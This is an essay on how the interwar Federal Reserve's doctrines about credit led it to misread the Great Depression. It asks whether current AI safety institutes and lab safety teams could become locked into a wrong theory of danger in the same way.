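# Mistaken theories of danger in safety institutions, from the interwar Federal Reserve to AI safety

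## The early Federal Reserve and today's AI safety bodies

Congress created the Federal Reserve System, the central bank of the United States, in 1913, after fifty years of recurring banking panics, so that banks could get cash when their depositors all wanted money at once. Its worst failure came less than twenty years later. Romer and Romer (2012), in *The Most Dangerous Idea in Federal Reserve History*, report that between 1929 and 1933 the US money stock fell 26 percent, prices fell 25 percent and output fell 27 percent. Wheelock, in *Monetary Policy in the Great Depression*, uses older data series and finds larger falls in money and output, about a third each. He also counts some 9,000 bank failures between 1930 and 1933, though some of those banks later reopened.

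Through most of this, the officials in charge thought money was plentiful. Interest rates were low and few banks borrowed from the Fed, and under the Fed's working theory both were signs of easy money.

Any institution meant to prevent a danger needs a theory of what that danger is. Since 2023, several governments have set up institutes to study the dangers of advanced AI, and AI companies employ their own safety staff. They also work from theories, but about a technology with a much shorter record than banking. Did a wrong theory cause the interwar Federal Reserve's failure, and if so, why did the theory persist as evidence against it accumulated? Could AI safety bodies hold on to a wrong theory in the same way, and which safeguards have helped institutions avoid this?

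### What the Federal Reserve was for

From 1863 to 1913 the United States had a national banking system but no central bank. A bank keeps only part of its deposits in cash and lends out the rest, so when many depositors withdraw their money on the same day, it has to call in loans and sell assets. If many banks do this together, asset prices fall and the trouble spreads to sound banks. Miron (1988), in *The Founding of the Fed and the Destabilization of the Post-1914 Economy*, treats recurring panics, with bank runs and stock market crashes, as the noteworthy feature of the period. Around the panic of 1907, inflation-adjusted stock prices fell by more than 40 percent in fourteen months.

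The founders' remedy was an "elastic" currency, which could expand when trade or frightened depositors needed more of it and shrink again afterwards. By that standard, the early Fed had some success. Miron calculates that the seasonal swing in short-term interest rates fell from more than 1.6 percentage points before 1914 to less than 0.4 afterwards. But output became less steady, as the standard deviation of annual real output growth rose from 3.19 percent between 1891 and 1914 to 4.28 percent between 1919 and 1928, before the Depression. Miron blames the Fed for much of this change, but acknowledges that the First World War and the breakdown of the international gold standard happened at the same time.

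Steady growth was not then the Fed's formal task. Miron argues that neither its founders nor the officials of its first twenty-five years thought it important to smooth short-term swings in output. They wanted calm credit and stock markets, and presumably expected the economy to do better for it in the long run. Bordo and Prescott (2019) note in *Federal Reserve Structure, Economic Ideas, and Monetary and Financial Policy* that Congress first set out full employment and price stability as objectives for the federal government in the Employment Act of 1946. Blaming the Fed of 1930 for failing to manage the business cycle therefore applies a later standard, but blaming it for the bank failures does not, since Congress created the system to prevent panics.

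### Structure, tools and gold

Americans had distrusted central banks for more than a century. Some feared that a central bank would serve Wall Street, and others that it would serve politicians in Washington. The Federal Reserve Act of 1913 was a compromise meant to address both fears. It set up twelve regional Reserve Banks and a Federal Reserve Board in Washington to oversee them. Each Reserve Bank was a corporation. The commercial banks that joined the system held its stock and elected six of its nine directors, but they could not sell the stock, and the law fixed their dividend at 6 percent.

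The Reserve Banks had two main tools. The first was lending through the discount window. A member bank brought in eligible paper, typically the short-term debt of a merchant or farmer, and received reserves in exchange, meaning cash or a balance at the Reserve Bank. The interest rate on these loans was called the discount rate, and each Reserve Bank was supposed to set its own to suit business in its district. The second tool was the open market purchase, in which the Fed bought government securities with newly created reserves. These reserves entered the banking system whether or not any bank had asked for a loan.

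The difference between lending to banks and buying securities on the open market mattered a good deal after 1929. A central bank can decide on its own to buy securities, but it can lend only when banks come to borrow, and Wheelock's figures show that relatively few did.

But such a decision was hard to reach in the early Fed. Money markets were national while the Reserve Banks were regional, and the law left it unclear whether the banks had to follow the Board's instructions. From 1922 a committee of five Reserve Bank heads coordinated purchases for the whole system. In March 1930 the Board replaced it with a conference of all twelve. Bordo and Prescott write that an individual Reserve Bank could opt out under either arrangement. Congress created the Federal Open Market Committee in 1933 and gave it its modern powers in 1935, with seven votes for the Board and five for the Reserve Banks.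 These reforms ended the Reserve Banks' freedom to opt out.

The gold standard limited how far the Federal Reserve could use either tool. The United States promised to exchange dollars for gold at a fixed price, and the law required the Reserve Banks to hold a minimum amount of gold against the money they issued. A central bank in that position has to watch its gold reserves, because people and foreign governments ask for gold when they lose confidence in the currency. Meltzer (2014) points out that no party to the 1913 debate doubted that the new system would follow the gold standard, and that the system therefore had little discretion.

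During the final panic, in the first week of March 1933, the New York Reserve Bank lost gold so fast that its reserves approached the legal minimum, below which it would have had to stop lending to banks in trouble. The Chicago Reserve Bank had ample gold but refused New York's request for a temporary loan, and the Board would not intervene.

### AI safety institutes and lab safety teams

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The oldest is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organization inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology with more than 100 technical staff. It describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Its staff test models for dangers to national security and public safety, often before a company releases them, and research safeguards.

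Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, think Britain's AISI has been highly effective since it started in November 2023, and count ten other countries with similar bodies. Its main weakness, they write, is that it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and Parliament would have to legislate to give it that power. In September 2026, according to press reports that they cite, the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days, but it had no legal means of insisting on it.

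Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the second half of 2026, when it became CAISSI. The new name ends in "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of AI abilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also checks foreign systems for hidden backdoors, tracks international competition, and represents US interests against "burdensome" foreign regulation. Its mandate therefore combines safety testing with promoting the industry. ExecutiveGov's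 *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* names Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI among the companies that have signed agreements.

The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to an Associated Press investigation, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, November 2026). It has had no permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the reporter that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings could be softened to suit the industry, while supporters think the move might bring the center more influence and money.

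The same investigation found that the center had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had begun asking in August why its reports on particular systems no longer appeared. The center still publishes guidance on methods, and NIST is taking public comments until February 2027 on the center's draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability an AI system gives its user. In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill to give the center a basis in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

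Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, provides for a separate American process, the classified testing of what AI models can do in cyberattack and defense. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before their first release to selected partners. Participation is voluntary here too. The federation objects that the same official sets the test and rules on the result, and that no outside expert is in a position to catch an error. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had finalized the testing framework in August but had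 not released it.

Lab safety teams work at AI companies, assessing and reducing the risks of the companies' own models. They can work with a model while it is still in training, which outsiders seldom can, and they know how their colleagues built it. A safety team can advise against a release, but it can stop one only if the executives, who want to sell the product, give it that authority, and they can take it back. Outside checks are limited in the United States, where the Associated Press describes the industry as largely trusted to police itself. In September 2026 Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not explained how it will monitor them.

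All these bodies rely on evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do, used to judge its risk. Testers might have a model try to break into a practice computer network and record how far it gets, or ask it for help with a dangerous laboratory procedure and have specialists grade the answers. AISI, for instance, compared the cyber abilities of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, with those of the leading closed models. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

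The Associated Press compares this kind of testing to car safety, where government engineers crash vehicles with dummies inside, publish the data and then set national standards. AISI and CAISI can do the testing when companies let them, but they cannot set standards that developers must meet.

### Operating doctrine, threat model and lock-in

An operating doctrine is the theory, written or not, that an institution uses to interpret its situation and choose its actions. The Fed's doctrine included a rule for telling easy money from tight. A threat model is narrower. It describes what could cause harm, how and when that could happen, and what would stop it. In one simple threat model for AI, a malicious person gets instructions for a weapon from a chatbot after its release, and training the chatbot to refuse prevents this. An institution that accepts this threat model will test refusals and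 have less reason to examine what the system does inside the company before release.

An institution is locked in when it would keep its theory even if the theory were false, because its evidence, staff, rules or incentives depend on it. A locked-in institution can hold a true theory and do no harm for years, and its staff may be unable to tell whether the theory is true. To establish lock-in, one has to ask what evidence would have led the institution to change its theory, and whether it could have received that evidence and given it weight.

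Experience corrects ordinary mistakes, such as a poor choice of tool, but the theory behind the tool can survive. After the First World War the Reserve Banks raised their discount rates and then waited too long to cut them, which led to a severe recession in 1920 and 1921. After heavy criticism, the Fed came within a few years to rely less on the discount rate and more on open market operations. Bordo and Prescott report Meltzer's view that the new procedures still put the old theory into practice.

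Officials captured by an industry knowingly serve it against the public purpose. Wheelock describes two groups of scholars who hold that Fed officials in the Depression knew money was tight. On one account, the officials acted for the commercial banks. On the other, they meant to let banks outside the Federal Reserve System fail so that member banks would profit. If either account is right, a better theory of money would have made no difference, because the officials already had one. Capture is harder to distinguish from lock-in when an industry's money or favor influences what officials sincerely believe. Such cases belong under lock-in, because the incentives work through the officials' theory.

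Some institutions understand the danger well enough but cannot act on it. AISI could have had an excellent threat model during the 17 days in September and October 2026 and still had no new American models to test. More authority solves that problem but not lock-in, and it may make matters worse, since the institution can then carry out the wrong policy more thoroughly.

Real cases mix these conditions. In the summer of 1930 the New York Reserve Bank proposed that the system do more to expand credit, and most of the other Reserve Banks opposed it. A Board with the powers it gained in 1935 might have overruled them, so structure contributed to the outcome. But in the correspondence, as Romer and Romer show, the opponents argued that credit was already cheap and more of it would do no good, not that they lacked authority.

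## What the Federal Reserve believed about credit and depressions

The Reserve Banks that opposed New York in the summer of 1930 had several reasons for thinking credit was cheap, some a century old. They had inherited the real bills doctrine, a rule about which loans are safe, from nineteenth-century bankers. Many of their officials also believed that depressions inevitably follow speculation, and hardly anyone at the Fed questioned the gold standard. In the 1920s Fed economists added the Riefler-Burgess doctrine, which used the money market to judge whether policy was easy or tight. An official could hold one of these beliefs and doubt another, and sensible people had reasons for each.

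### The real bills doctrine

A real bill is a short-term debt that finances the production or sale of actual goods. If a mill needs $1,000 to buy cotton, its bank can lend it the money for ninety days by adding $1,000 to the mill's account. People can make payments from bank accounts, so the bank has created $1,000 of new money. When the mill sells its cloth and repays the loan three months later, the new money disappears.

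Bankers called such a loan self-liquidating, because the sale of the goods pays it off. A loan to buy shares or land brings no new goods to market, and supporters of the doctrine feared that the money it created would stay in circulation and push up prices. They concluded that if banks lent only on real bills, the amount of money would rise and fall with trade, so a country could have neither too much nor too little.

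Fed officials never put this into mathematics, but Humphrey (2000), in *Monetary Policy Frameworks and Indicators for the Federal Reserve in the 1920s*, condenses their speeches and testimony into a chain of equalities. The value of goods in production equals the value of the bills that businesses offer as security. The bills equal the loans that businesses ask for, and banks supply loans to match. Since banks lend by creating money, the loans equal the money stock. The result is

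M = PQ

where M is the money stock, P the price of goods and Q their quantity. Officials took P and Q as given, the work of harvests, technology and other forces outside banking. On this view money follows trade, and the Federal Reserve comes last in the chain. Banks have to hold reserves equal to some fraction of M, and they can get those reserves at the discount window.

The doctrine addressed a complaint that most reformers shared before 1913, that the supply of currency depended on the federal debt instead of on trade because national banks could issue notes only against government bonds. *The Real Bills Views of the Founders of the Fed* (Hetzel 2014) quotes Carter Glass, the congressman who steered the Federal Reserve Act through the House, on the consequences. In slack seasons country banks sent their idle money to New York, where banks lent it to people buying shares. When business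 revived, the country banks wanted the money back, interest rates shot up and panic spread. Paul Warburg, a German-born banker who campaigned for a central bank, saw a better model in London, where a bank could always turn a good commercial bill into cash at the Bank of England. Since everyone knew this, nobody needed to hoard cash.

The doctrine still makes sense as advice to a single bank, because a bank whose loans fall due every few weeks can meet withdrawals more easily than one that has lent against land. But the doctrine's supporters treated a rule for keeping one bank safe as a rule for setting a whole country's money supply. Humphrey suspects that the doctrine also appealed to officials because nobody could blame them for inflation or deflation if they supplied only what trade demanded.

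The Federal Reserve Board published its own version of the doctrine in its *Tenth Annual Report* of 1923. It considered credit sound if the total kept pace with the value of output and the loans went to productive uses. The Board added that credit should not finance goods that firms were stockpiling in the hope of higher prices. It had learned this from the boom and slump of 1919 to 1921, when firms built up large stocks and then dumped them. Humphrey points out that the addition contradicts the pure doctrine, in which any loan for production is sound.

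Benjamin Strong, who headed the New York Reserve Bank until his death in 1928, disagreed with those at the Fed who believed that a bill showed where the money went. He objected that a merchant could borrow against real goods and spend the money on shares. Historians disagree about how much of the real bills doctrine he accepted. Timberlake (2007) writes in *Gold Standards and the Real Bills Doctrine in U.S. Monetary Policy* that Strong rejected all of it, while Humphrey thinks Strong kept some parts.

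### Why the rule cannot control money

The rule measures goods in dollars, and their dollar value depends partly on how much money is in circulation. If a warehouse holds goods worth $1,000, the owner can offer a bill for that amount, and a bank that lends against it puts new money into circulation. If the extra spending raises prices by 10 percent, the same goods can back a bill for $1,100, so the bank can create another $100 although nobody has produced anything more. If prices rise by 10 percent again, the goods can back $1,210, and every banker will still have obeyed the rule.

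The rule also works in reverse. If prices fall by 10 percent, the goods in the warehouse will support a loan of only $900. The owner repays the old loan of $1,000, takes out a new one for $900, and $100 of money disappears. With less money to spend, people buy less and prices fall again. After two more 10 percent falls, the goods support a loan of $729, and the money stock has shrunk by 27 percent with the same goods on the shelves. In a real slump output falls as well, which removes more bills. The old loans also stop being self-liquidating, since a merchant who owes $1,000 and sells the goods for $900 cannot repay the full loan from the sale.

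If prices move in proportion to money, nothing in the rule stops either spiral. For a fixed output Q, the equation M = PQ holds at any price level P as long as the money supply M moves with it. Humphrey traces the error to the assumption that prices and output are given, when changes in money help to move both. Critics at the time also objected to the doctrine's assumption that borrowers spend the new money once and then return it to the bank. They argued that people might spend it several times before the loan fell due, and that the bank might lend it out again afterwards.

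Timberlake argues that the error did little harm as long as banks had to pay out gold on demand. Banks that created too much money lost gold to their customers and had to lend less, while those that created too little accumulated idle reserves and became more willing to lend. Without this check, the spiral could become severe. During the German inflation of 1922 and 1923, Rudolf Havenstein, the head of the Reichsbank, believed that business and government needed more money because prices were rising, and that his bank had a duty to supply it.

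Sargent and Wallace offer a limited modern defense of the doctrine in *The real bills doctrine vs. the quantity theory*, treating it as a case for letting banks lend freely. In their model economies, money and prices fluctuate more under such a system, but this does not make everyone worse off, so the fluctuations alone do not show which system is better. Sargent and Wallace thus accept the critics' point about prices, which Fed officials in the 1920s would not have done.

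### Depressions as the price of speculation

Hetzel traces the belief that busts come from earlier speculation back to the panic of 1819. Americans had borrowed heavily to buy western land, and when land prices collapsed, a report of the Pennsylvania legislature blamed a spirit "akin to gambling". Hetzel also describes a large monetary contraction in those years. The Treasury withdrew the paper notes it had issued during the War of 1812. In 1818 the Bank of the United States, a national bank short of gold and silver, told its branches to renew loans only if borrowers paid 12.5 percent of the sum in coin. It then demanded coin from the state banks, and when those banks failed, it seized the land they held as security. People later remembered the speculation more than the shortage of money.

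Later panics seemed to confirm the lesson. In a speech in 1913 Elihu Root, a Republican senator from New York, described a boom in which easy money draws more and more people into business while profit margins shrink, until one weak firm fails and others fall after it like a row of bricks. He said this had happened before the panics of 1837, 1857, 1873, 1893 and 1907. Reckless lending had come before many panics, but some kind of boom comes before almost any slump. The pattern therefore could not show that speculation had caused a particular slump, or that the slump had to be long.

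Economists gave the belief a more careful form, which historians call liquidationism. They argued that in a boom, people take on debts they cannot repay and build factories whose output they cannot sell at a profit. A slump exposes these mistakes, and recovery has to wait until owners have sold off or closed the bad investments. This is partly sensible, since cheap loans can keep a hopeless business going and tie up workers and materials. Wheelock reports that the economist Friedrich Hayek went further in 1932 and blamed attempts to lower interest rates for making the depression longer and worse.

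For a central bank, the belief meant that the time to act was during the boom. In 1941, the Harvard economist Alvin Hansen described the Fed's philosophy as the view that once a boom had run its course, the depression had to as well. Similar ideas lay behind the discount rate increases before the recession of 1920 and 1921. The New York Reserve Bank raised its rate from 4 to 7 percent within about six months. Senator Robert Owen blamed the Fed for the recession and the fall in prices. The Board replied that it had wanted to moderate credit flowing into "speculative and non-essential channels". It explained the lower prices one commodity at a time, saying, for instance, that speculators had pushed up the price of sugar until people bought less of it. Hetzel concludes that the Board did not think the general level of prices was its responsibility.

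Combined with the real bills doctrine, the belief made monetary expansion in a slump look dangerous as well as useless. If businesses had few goods to finance, the extra money would probably go into shares instead. Adolph Miller, a member of the Federal Reserve Board, applied this argument to the recession of 1927, when the Fed bought securities and cut its discount rate. He told the Senate in 1931 that businesses had not been asking for more money, and that the purchases were one of the costliest errors any banking system had made in 75 years. He thought they had fed the stock market boom and so led to the crash.

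### Gold and the memory of paper money

The main alternative to gold that Americans knew was paper money printed in wartime. Congress authorized $400 million of "greenbacks" during the Civil War, and in 1870 prices were still 45 percent above their 1860 level. In 1912 the National Monetary Commission, whose plan became the model for the Federal Reserve Act, wrote that governments that issued money directly had always met with disaster. The German inflation a decade later gave officials a fresh example. They had no precedent for a central bank keeping the value of paper money stable without promising to redeem it in gold.

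The gold standard also limited what politicians and officials could do with money. Strong told Congress in 1928 that stabilizing business without regard to gold would depend on "human judgment and the management of prices", which he did not believe in. Wheelock writes that the Fed saw defending the gold standard as its fundamental mission and would give up short-run stability to preserve it.

But the gold standard and the real bills doctrine implied different rules for how much money a country should have. Under a gold standard the money stock grows when gold comes in, while under the real bills doctrine it grows when trade does. In the early 1920s a great deal of gold came in. The Fed feared inflation and reduced its own lending to offset the gold, which Strong described as using Federal Reserve credit as an "elastic buffer". This kept prices fairly steady, but it also weakened the automatic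 check on bank lending that Timberlake describes. Money was still tied to gold, but by then the Fed held almost half of the world's gold reserves and could influence the value of gold itself, according to the *Archive for the 'Robert Hetzel' Category* on Uneasy Money, a blog on monetary economics.

### The scissors effect and the Riefler-Burgess doctrine

Open market operations did not fit the real bills doctrine, because they did not depend on a merchant's need for a loan and the government debt the Fed bought did not finance trade. In 1922 and 1923, officials noticed something that made the new tool easier to accept.

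If the Fed buys $100 million of government securities, the sellers deposit the payment and their banks' reserves rise by $100 million. Banks that are in debt to the Fed use the new reserves to repay it, so the Fed's lending to them falls by about $100 million and total Federal Reserve credit hardly changes. When the Fed sells securities, banks borrow back the reserves they lose, and the total again hardly changes. The economist Harold Reed named this the scissors effect in 1930.

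Some officials saw the effect as a way to test the needs of trade. If the Fed sold securities and the banks brought in enough real bills to recover all the reserves they had lost, then trade must have needed the money. Winfield Riefler and W. Randolph Burgess, two Fed economists, had a more ambitious idea, which Strong supported. They reasoned that the Fed could control how much the banks owed it, because its purchases reduced their debts and its sales increased them. They thought this mattered because banks disliked being in debt to the Fed, even when they could lend the money on at a profit. Banks with large debts would call in loans and make fewer new ones, which would raise interest rates, and banks that had paid off their debts would lend more freely, which would lower them.

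The Riefler-Burgess doctrine therefore gave the Fed two gauges, the amount that member banks owed it and the level of market interest rates. According to the doctrine, money was easy when both were low. This assumed that banks disliked being in debt to the Fed, and some evidence suggests that this dislike was weak. Staff of the Federal Reserve (2016) report that about a third of member banks, some 3,000 out of 9,000, borrowed in any given month of the 1920s, with notably little stigma. But a bank can borrow often and still be anxious to repay quickly, so these figures do not refute Riefler and Burgess.

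The economist Mark Toma doubts that the Fed was steering credit at all. In *The Riefler-Burgess Doctrine* (2013), he contrasts the view of an active Fed with a model in which the Reserve Banks regulated themselves. *Coming to Terms with the Scissors Effect* (2013) tests the two accounts on data from 1922 to 1928. Federal Reserve credit rose every harvest season, when farmers and merchants needed more currency, and fell again afterwards. The Fed's loans to banks followed the same pattern, but its holdings of government securities did not. If officials had been managing seasonal changes in credit through open market operations, those holdings would presumably have moved too. Toma finds the evidence consistent with self-regulation, and some of it inconsistent with active control by the Fed.

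La Croix and Williams (1988), in *Open Market Operations, Gold Flows, and the Scissors Effect*, also think open market operations had little effect in the 1920s. Banks could borrow freely, so they could undo whatever the Fed did to their reserves. They conclude that the discount rate determined monetary conditions, and that the main result of the bond purchases was a capital gain for the Fed.

If these economists are right, officials were wrong to credit the purchases of 1924 and 1927 with reviving business. But the economists' finding applies only while banks owe the Fed money, because banks offset its purchases by repaying what they owe, and by 1930 many of them owed very little.

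### What the gauges read in a slump

In March 1926, Strong told the heads of the other Reserve Banks that if a recession began while member banks owed the Fed $500 million or $600 million in all, the Fed should consider buying securities to relieve the pressure. He also used borrowing by New York City banks as a gauge. He considered money tight when they owed about $100 million or more, and conditions comfortable when they owed $50 million or less.

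| Month | Industrial production (index) | Owed by all member banks ($ million) | Owed by New York City banks ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1924 | 100 | 574 | 85 |
| July 1924 | 84 | 315 | 13 |
| July 1929 | 124 | 1,096 | 319 |
| January 1930 | 106 | 501 | 39 |
| July 1930 | 93 | 226 | 0 |
| July 1931 | 82 | 169 | 0 |

At the start of 1924, banks' debts to the Fed were in the range that Strong thought called for action, and the Fed bought about $450 million of securities that year. The slump of 1930 was much worse, with industrial production falling by a quarter in the twelve months to July, but the New York banks owed the Fed nothing. By Strong's measure, money was about as easy as it could be. Wheelock concludes that following this guide could let the money supply shrink more in a more severe slump.

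Banks' debt to the Fed failed as a gauge of whether they had enough money, because it can be low for opposite reasons. Banks may have plenty of reserves, as the Riefler-Burgess doctrine assumed. But their customers may instead have stopped asking for loans, or the banks may be so afraid of a run that they pay off their debts and keep whatever cash they can get. The Fed may also have been turning them away. Timberlake quotes the economist Clark Warburton, who wrote that in the early 1930s the Reserve Banks discouraged borrowing "almost to the point of prohibition", even by banks that were losing deposits. If Warburton was right, the Fed was itself lowering the figure it relied on.

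Interest rates misled officials because prices were falling. A business that borrows $100 at 2 percent has to repay $102 after a year. If prices have fallen by 10 percent in the meantime, $102 buys as much as about $113 did when the business took out the loan. The real interest rate, which allows for the change in prices, is

1.02 / 0.90 − 1 = 0.133, or about 13 percent.

An official looking only at the stated rate of 2 percent would call this easy money. The actual figures were close to this example. Humphrey puts the real rate on short-term government debt at 10.5 percent in mid-1931, more than six percentage points higher than in 1929, although market rates had fallen to a third of their October 1929 level. He calculates this from actual price changes. Borrowers who had not expected prices to fall so far would have thought their loans were cheaper when they took them out, but they still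 had to repay them in dollars that bought more.

Wheelock shows that yields on riskier corporate bonds rose during the first three years of the Depression, so even some stated interest rates were a warning. Lenders lent cheaply to the government and the safest borrowers but charged others more.

### The framework the Fed turned down

Fed officials could have used other gauges. Irving Fisher of Yale and other American economists had spent two decades making the quantity theory of money measurable. The theory starts from the equation MV = PT, where M is the amount of money, V is the number of times a year people spend each dollar, P is the price level, and T is the volume of trade. The equation is true by definition, and the theory adds that changes in money cause changes in prices and that the Fed can control money.

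Fisher used the theory to explain booms and slumps. When the money stock grows, prices rise, but bankers are slow to raise the interest they charge, so the real interest rate falls. Businesses then make larger profits, expand and hire. When the money stock shrinks, prices fall faster than interest rates, so the real rate rises and businesses cut back. A central bank that followed this theory would watch the price level, the money stock and the real interest rate, and would create more money in a slump, whereas the real bills doctrine called for creating less.

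The statistical evidence was suggestive. Holbrook Working found that prices followed changes in money most closely after six to eight months. Fisher compared past price changes with the volume of trade and reported a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. Carl Snyder, a statistician at the New York Reserve Bank who built many of the series, estimated that money had to grow by 4 percent a year to keep prices steady. But the methods were crude, and results could depend on the years chosen. A critic calculated a correlation of only 0.23 for one early comparison of predicted and actual prices, covering 1878 to 1901. Fisher replied with a correlation of 0.97 for 1896 to 1909.

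Congress held hearings between 1926 and 1928 on a bill to make stable prices a goal of the Fed, and Fed officials opposed it. Some of their objections were reasonable. Miller said that the price level responded too slowly to give a useful warning, and his colleague Charles Hamlin asked which of several price indexes the Fed should follow if they moved in different directions. Other objections came from the real bills doctrine. Miller insisted that the public determined how much money was in circulation and that the Fed had no appreciable control over it. Anyone who believed this could not use the money stock to judge the Fed's policy.

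Humphrey argues that the Fed had a choice between two frameworks and rejected the better one, and that the first years of the Depression tested both. By 1931 prices had fallen by more than a tenth since 1929, so Hamlin's worry about conflicting indexes no longer had much force. Lauchlin Currie, then a doctoral student at Harvard, built a series showing that the money stock fell by 3.7 percent in 1930 and 6.3 percent in 1931. In 1930 alone, money growth was nearly 8 percentage points below Snyder's 4 percent. Humphrey says that Currie's figures were fully available to the Fed, which slightly overstates the case, since Currie submitted his thesis in January 1931 and didn't publish the series in a book until 1934. But the Fed could have calculated the figures itself from reports it regularly collected from banks.

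It is less certain that the figures would have changed anyone's mind. Humphrey argues more broadly that officials need a theory before they can decide what to measure or what a measurement means. The Board followed the price index, but it watched for signs of speculation and took falling prices as the end of a speculative boom. An official who accepted M = PQ would also have expected the money stock to shrink when prices and output were falling.

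## How the belief survived the evidence of 1929 to 1937

The Federal Reserve acted against the slump at first. According to Friedman and Schwartz (1965), in *Development of Monetary Policy*, the New York Reserve Bank bought $160 million of government securities around the stock market crash of October 1929, although the system's committee had permission to buy only $25 million a week. The Board in Washington complained that New York had acted without its approval, but agreed to further purchases in late November. Adolph Miller voted against them because "money was now cheap and would be made cheaper". The New York Bank also cut its discount rate from 5 percent at the start of November 1929 to 3 percent by May 1930.

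Business kept getting worse. Most officials who saw interest rates and production fall together concluded that more money would not help, though they could have concluded that the Fed had done too little.

### The debate of summer 1930

In early June 1930 George Harrison, Strong's successor as head of the New York Reserve Bank, proposed that the system buy $25 million of securities a week for two weeks. Some of his directors thought the plan too small and complained that the system gave its remedies "in homeopathic doses", but Harrison expected the other Reserve Banks to reject anything larger. They accepted his plan. During those two weeks the system's holdings of bankers' acceptances (short-term trade debts that a bank has guaranteed) fell, which largely canceled the effect of the purchases. When Harrison asked to continue, the executive committee of the new conference of the twelve Reserve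 Banks refused by four votes to one.

New York considered buying securities on its own but decided to try persuasion instead. In July Harrison wrote to the heads of all the other Reserve Banks, arguing that tight money in the two years before the slump had helped to cause it, and that no earlier depression had ended before the bond market recovered. He admitted that there was little demand for short-term loans. But he reasoned that if the Fed bought securities, banks would put the reserves they couldn't use at short term into bonds, and companies could raise long-term funds again. He could not promise a recovery, but he saw no appreciable harm in trying.

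Only Eugene Black of Atlanta and George Seay of Richmond clearly agreed with him. The other officials gave four replies, most of which came up again in later years.

Some officials answered that the slump was the result of past excess, so money could not cure it. Lynn Talley of Dallas compared the economy to a patient who had died in a doctor's care and could not be revived with "artificial respiration". Romer and Romer quote another official who called the consequences of "an economic debauch" inevitable.

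Others relied on the indicators, which already showed easy credit. John Calkins of San Francisco described credit as "cheap and redundant", and George Norris of Philadelphia thought it unwise to push down interest rates that were already "abnormally low".

Calkins also believed the tool had done all it could. He wrote that the credit "forcibly fed to the market" so far had done no considerable good, and that each further injection without result would make later ones less useful.

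James McDougal of Chicago gave the fourth reply, which was that more action would use up resources or start new speculation. He wanted the system to keep "a position of strength" for future demands, and warned that speculation could break out somewhere other than the stock market. W. B. Geery of Minneapolis feared that easy finance would lead to still more overproduction.

Officials who held the real bills doctrine saw no conflict between calling the purchases useless and calling them dangerous. The replies were flawed because they became more persuasive as the slump got worse. A deeper slump suggested greater excesses beforehand and made the gauges show easier money.

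Calkins thought the Fed had tried expansion and seen it fail. A quantity theorist would have asked whether it had expanded at all. Friedman and Schwartz calculate that total Federal Reserve credit, seasonally adjusted, fell by $590 million between August 1929 and October 1930. Banks repaid nearly twice as much borrowing as the Fed added through net purchases of government securities. About $210 million in gold entered the country, and in the early 1920s the Fed would have cut its credit by about that much to offset the inflow. This time it let credit fall by almost three times as much. The money stock also fell, and in the previous fifty-four years it had fallen by a larger percentage over a period of that length only four times. The Board's annual report nevertheless described the policy of 1930 as one of "monetary ease".

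In a long memorandum for a meeting that September, Norris complained that less than a sixth of Federal Reserve credit came from loans that banks had asked for, and that the policy reversed the principles of the Board's *Tenth Annual Report* of 1923. Friedman and Schwartz draw the opposite conclusion from the same report, because with the stock market boom over and no speculation in commodities, new credit was likely to go to the productive uses that the report favored. Even the real bills doctrine therefore left some room for expansion in 1930, but most officials interpreted it in light of the boom they blamed themselves for not stopping.

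New York's case was less firm than this suggests. Harrison's letter did not mention the money stock. His directors acknowledged a "real difference of opinion" among capable people about whether cheap credit alone could revive business, and Harrison had doubts himself. In September, when Snyder urged him to fight the deflation with more purchases, he replied that doing so would divide the system. Leading bankers on the Federal Advisory Council sided with the opponents. But in July 1930 the Royal Bank of Canada's newsletter called for immediate and decisive action by the Reserve Banks to put new funds into the market.

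### The natural experiment in Mississippi

A few months later, the Atlanta and St. Louis Reserve Banks responded in opposite ways to a banking panic in Mississippi. The border between their districts ran across the middle of the state. Richardson and Troost (2009), in *Monetary Intervention Mitigated Banking Panics during the Great Depression*, use this border to compare the two policies.

The Atlanta Fed followed a rule associated with the English journalist Walter Bagehot, who argued in 1873 that a central bank should lend freely in a panic to sound banks that are short of cash. It had faced four panics before the Depression, and each time it rushed cash to the area and restored calm. One began in 1929, when a fruit fly infestation ruined citrus growers in Florida and depositors started runs on banks in and around Tampa. *Arresting Banking Panics* finds that the Atlanta Fed stopped this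 panic from spreading by sending currency.

The St. Louis Fed followed the real bills doctrine. During panics it limited its lending and sometimes refused even paper that the law allowed it to accept. It also asked for double collateral, so a bank had to hand over $2 of its most liquid assets to get $1 of cash.

On November 7, 1930, Caldwell and Company, which controlled the largest financial group in the South, collapsed in Nashville. In the next three weeks, the Atlanta Fed's total credit to its member banks rose by more than $8.1 million, while the St. Louis Fed's fell by more than $11.8 million. Mississippi's banks had no ties to Caldwell, and there was no panic there for six weeks. Then on December 19 the state closed three banks, one of them because of embezzlement. Runs spread across the state within a week, and forty-nine banks soon closed. Deposits fell by nearly 30 percent at a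 time of year when money from the harvest usually raised them by 20 to 30 percent.

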